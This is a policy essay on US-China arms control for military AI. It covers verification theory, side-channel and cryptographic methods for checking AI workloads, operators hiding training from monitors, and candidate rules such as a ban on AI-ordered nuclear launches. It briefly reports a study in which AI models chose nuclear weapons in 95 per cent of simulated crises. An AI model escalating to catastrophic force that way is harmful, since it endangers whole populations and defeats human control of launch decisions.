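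Suppose the weapon is worth twice as much as the deal and takes almost no resources to attempt, as a software change might. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the watching state needs an 11 per cent chance of spotting the attempt. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, it needs 43 per cent. These figures are invented, but real weapons differ in the same way. Spies had years to spot a battleship being built, but an engineer can change a drone's software in an afternoon.

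A disadvantage of bans is that they can require more monitoring than higher limits. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra warheads change little when the other side already has a hundred.

Two states can make a deal without inspections if spies and satellites can watch closely enough. Otherwise the arming state has to reveal enough to reassure its rival, but not so much that the rival would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. Sometimes no amount of openness meets both conditions. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Full inspections would have helped Washington overthrow him, so he obstructed them even after he had suspended the programmes.

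A better method of checking compliance can make a deal possible. In the 1980s the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at its own factories. The 1987 treaty banning those missiles used narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor, for use at one Soviet factory, that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without exposing the technical details of permitted missiles.

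### Why some technologies are harder to control

The second theory, from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), concerns technology that has both military and civilian uses, as nearly all technology does. Two properties matter. If outsiders cannot easily tell the military version from the civilian one, they need closer inspections. If armed forces and companies use the technology for many purposes, those inspections expose more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties, and the results were broadly as follows:

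| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: treaties that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space weapons since 1970: talks but no treaties |

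Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it has many uses and weapons based on it are hard to recognise. The only treaty they find covering such a technology is the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because whatever makes a system military will be hidden in its code, and because many weapons and products will contain AI.

A technology's military and peaceful uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and missiles, and a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964. By about 1970 its missiles sat in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. Spacecraft became harder to classify once they could dock with satellites, because a craft able to repair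 a satellite could also wreck it. Three sets of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Both theories explain most of the table well. The test ban and the missile agreements covered only what each side could watch from outside, and the quarrel over inspecting underground tests is an example of the trade-off. The audit agreement also fits, although it didn't concern weapons, because China let inspectors in only after several state-controlled companies had announced that they would delist. Fentanyl fits as well, since it was fairly easy to ban as a class, while its widely used ingredients were harder to ban.

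Neither theory explains why the superpowers failed to ban tests of missiles with several warheads, even though radar could have monitored the tests. The United States was ahead and wanted to stay ahead. They also don't explain why so many governments signed a germ weapons treaty that nobody could check. But Coe and Vaynman's inequality does predict that the Soviets would cheat on it, since Soviet planners apparently valued the weapons highly and saw little risk of discovery.

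The 2015 promise on commercial hacking is the exception that matters most for AI. Vaynman and Volpe found no agreement limiting cyber weapons, but Obama and Xi banned one way of using them. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach to AI, managing behaviour rather than capabilities and watching for the effects of what a state does. The two accept that a victim could then respond only after the damage is done.

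The theories are more useful for explaining what governments can limit than when they will do it. In her later book, Vaynman partly addresses the question of timing by arguing that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### Checking what an AI system does

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns chips, data centres and the training of large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how governments could find computing hardware, confirm that known hardware is not running a large training run, and confirm that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. It uses the amount of computing in training as a rough measure of danger because the science of AI safety is not yet advanced enough to support a better rule.

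A ban on a use needs different evidence, and newer work has gone part of the way towards providing it:

- Electric power: a chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model, answers users or does unrelated work. The recordings behind *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) include 930 ordinary ones and 680 in which the operator tried to mislead the observer, each five seconds long. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) deals with an operator who declares that chips are only answering users and hides training among the answers.
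- Data traffic: *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre and the outside world, as raw evidence of what the chips did. It leaves aside whether the work was allowed.
- Content: *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running software over every request to a model, every tool the model uses and every answer it gives, to detect prohibited research. This comes closest to checking a use, but it assumes that monitors have already located the vast majority of the world's AI chips.
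- Mathematical proof: cryptography can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's internal values. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite a test in which one such proof took 803 seconds on a single chip. The same type of chip normally produced 668 tokens, or pieces of words, every second, so checking the work took about 500,000 times as long as doing it. The existing methods also reveal the model's design, which companies try to keep secret.

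All these methods need the operator's cooperation, and most would reveal little about what a model is being used for. A chip would probably draw much the same current whether the model was answering questions about football or choosing targets. Reading the requests would show the difference, but no military will let a rival read what its officers ask a planning system.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting monitoring devices to the chips inside weapons. A government could switch off a device that only reports, and would be most tempted to do so as a war began. The arrangement might still hold if each side could respond by switching off its own devices. A device that enforces a rule would give a firmer guarantee, but each side would have to confirm, without learning too much about the rest of the weapon, that the other had installed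 it correctly. Nobody has yet shown how to do this, so AI has no equivalent of the 1987 factory sensor.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even if monitoring works, suspicion of tampering could undermine an agreement. It suggests that, as a last resort, countries might unplug their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, though this would mean losing everything the chips would have earned.

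Informants may be better than monitoring instruments at revealing some uses of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort and would give whistleblowers protection and asylum. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after about sixteen years.

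### Six possible rules

| Rule | Can the two sides define it? | What would each give up? | How would a breach show? | Who would write the details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may not decide to use nuclear weapons | Yes, if it covers only the decision | Almost nothing | Probably through a leak or a defector | Nuclear commanders |
| No AI-run cyber attacks on nuclear command systems | Partly, because civilians share some of the networks | A fast way to disable missiles | The victim might find an intruder but not its sender | Cyber commands and intelligence agencies |
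| No major operation without a human | Only after defining "major" | Almost nothing | Hardly ever | Military staffs |
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | With difficulty | Drones that hunt infantry | From battlefield evidence, once a war had started | Defence ministries |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Through agreed tests | Some freedom to release models | Through tests of public models | Civilian regulators and AI companies |
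| A duty to report serious incidents | Through a written list | Some secrecy | The victim might find out independently | A named office in each country |

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons has the best prospects of any AI ban. Perry World House suggests that AI may offer more room for agreement in the nuclear field than elsewhere, and notes that governments have found it easy to disavow machine launches but have not formally renounced them. The fear behind the ban has some experimental support. Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced AI models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

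Beijing would probably resist a wider rule. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Sun would instead examine the command system step by step for limits that both sides could accept. Jiang proposes adding a ban on unmanned vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, which are somewhat easier to check than software. The ban would start in places such as the Taiwan Strait and might later become a treaty.

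Cyber attacks on nuclear command are just as dangerous but harder to rule out. Jiang wants neither country to interfere with the AI systems the other uses in nuclear command or feed them false data. But these networks are widely spread and include civilian parts, and neither government will hand over a list of the parts that matter, because an attacker could use it to pick targets. Washington might also have to give up more than Beijing. According to Jiang, it has for years pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy of disabling enemy missiles before they fly, partly by hacking. Because a rule against only AI-run attacks would let human hackers continue, it would be easier to accept but much less useful.

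Trump and Xi could adopt the rule on major operations immediately, because people already order such operations. The rule would matter more if it required a named officer to approve any first shot at the other country's forces. The country fired on would at least know about it, and a government that blamed its software would be admitting that it broke the rule.

Autonomous weapons that target people fail almost every test in the two theories. Cheap commercial drones resemble military ones, and armies and companies use them for many purposes. In a war over Taiwan, a country that broke a ban would quickly gain a large advantage, with little risk of being caught beforehand.

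The rule on biological weapons looks the most practical of those that would bind companies. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of the American company Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. Singer would have the two sides start with how to test models, including how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. He would bar both from sharing specialised biological knowledge that could add to the danger, or the prompts that extract sensitive information.

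Testing the other side's public models would miss the models that companies keep for internal use, which are often the strongest. CNAS also warns that mutual distrust over the origins and handling of COVID-19 complicates any discussion of misuse.

The two governments could quickly agree on a duty to report incidents because they have already agreed to set up a channel, though such a duty would not ban anything. Qi Haotian, in the Tsinghua collection, suggests short messages that give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure the sender is about who caused it, any signs of faked evidence, and what the sender has done to contain the incident. Officials would leave the question of blame for later. For accidents involving unmanned vehicles and space equipment, Jiang suggests borrowing from the procedures for investigating air crashes. A government would still be unlikely to report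 its own secret operation if it went wrong.

### How a nuclear ban might work

Suppose Trump and Xi approve this sentence: "Neither country will allow an AI system to order or launch a nuclear attack without a decision by its national leader." It adds little to the Lima promise, so their staffs could clear it in weeks and publish it as a joint statement, but turning it into a rule would take longer.

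Officials would first have to define an AI system. A definition that covered only systems that learn from data would miss older kinds of automation, such as Perimeter, a partly automatic system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed Soviet leaders. A safer definition would include any software that can start a launch or send a launch order.

"Decision" would be harder to define. A leader could sign an order in peacetime telling a machine to fire whenever certain sensors agreed, and claim that a human had decided. The text would therefore have to require a decision about a particular attack, made after the warning arrived. It could also require that the leader hear from an officer who had compared the warning with at least one source that no AI system had processed. American and Chinese drafters would then have to settle whether "launch" includes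 fuelling missiles, moving them out of their bases or changing their targets.

Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, and the Pentagon's policy office would do the work for the United States. China's work would be done by the Central Military Commission and the Rocket Force, which operates most of the country's nuclear missiles. Bessent and He Lifeng would have to hand the subject over to these bodies. The hotline and the rules for ships each took six or seven months of talks, so a text of a few pages by the end of 2027 seems possible if both countries send the right officers.

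Beijing might also ask the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jiang writes that some Chinese experts see such a promise as the best way to reduce time pressure on leaders. China has made that promise, but the United States never has. If Beijing made it a condition, the talks would probably stall.

Each government could publish its policy, review its own systems for faults and share whatever findings it could discuss openly, as Jiang proposes. Officers could also meet every year to answer questions, but these checks would not catch a government determined to cheat. The ban would depend instead on leaders wanting to keep the launch decision for themselves. A leader could stop wanting this if they expected an attack that would kill the whole government within minutes.

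Suppose that a few years later a Chinese warning satellite mistakes the launch of an American space rocket for an attack. American intelligence detects that crews at several Chinese bases began preparing missiles within forty seconds, too soon for anyone to have consulted a commander. Washington complains that a machine gave the order. Beijing answers that software raised the alert level, that nobody ordered an attack, and that the Americans know about it only because they were spying.

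If the text banned only launches, Beijing would be right. If it also covered preparations, Washington would have a case but might not want to make it, because the evidence would reveal how it listens to Chinese bases. Coe and Vaynman call this a "disclosure dilemma". A private meeting of officers, like the commission that handled complaints about the 1972 missile treaty, would let the Americans raise the matter without publishing what they knew. The officers might then agree on which preparations software may begin by itself.

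### Optimists and sceptics

The optimists have fairly modest aims. Perry World House argues that rapid technical change is less of an obstacle than people claim, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a rule agreed now would apply for years before their practices settled. It adds that companies developed much of this technology, so many of the standards and testing methods are already public. CNAS considers military AI the easiest subject for the two countries to make progress on, since both want to avoid accidental escalation. Singer thinks both sides now take extreme risks seriously, which they did not in 2024, but he rejects trading chips for safety promises and calls a grand bargain unrealistic.

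Sceptics question whether limits on AI could be verified and whether rival governments would want to accept them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors could distinguish types of Soviet missile by the neutrons they emitted. AI has no such signature, and methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider essential. It also argues that the United States becomes so attached to the arms control process that it keeps honouring agreements long after the other side has stopped.

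The cases partly support that last charge. The United States kept quiet about radioactive leaks from Soviet underground tests, partly because its own tests leaked too. But it pressed Moscow over the Siberian radar for six years, and in 2018 it publicly accused China of breaking the hacking promise.

The sceptics have the stronger argument on weapons that either military badly wants, and no current research on verification refutes it. Their argument has much less force against the nuclear ban, because neither leader would have to give up anything essential. The optimists' harder task is to show that promises that require little sacrifice lead to ones that require more, since a full test ban has still not entered into force more than sixty years after the partial one.
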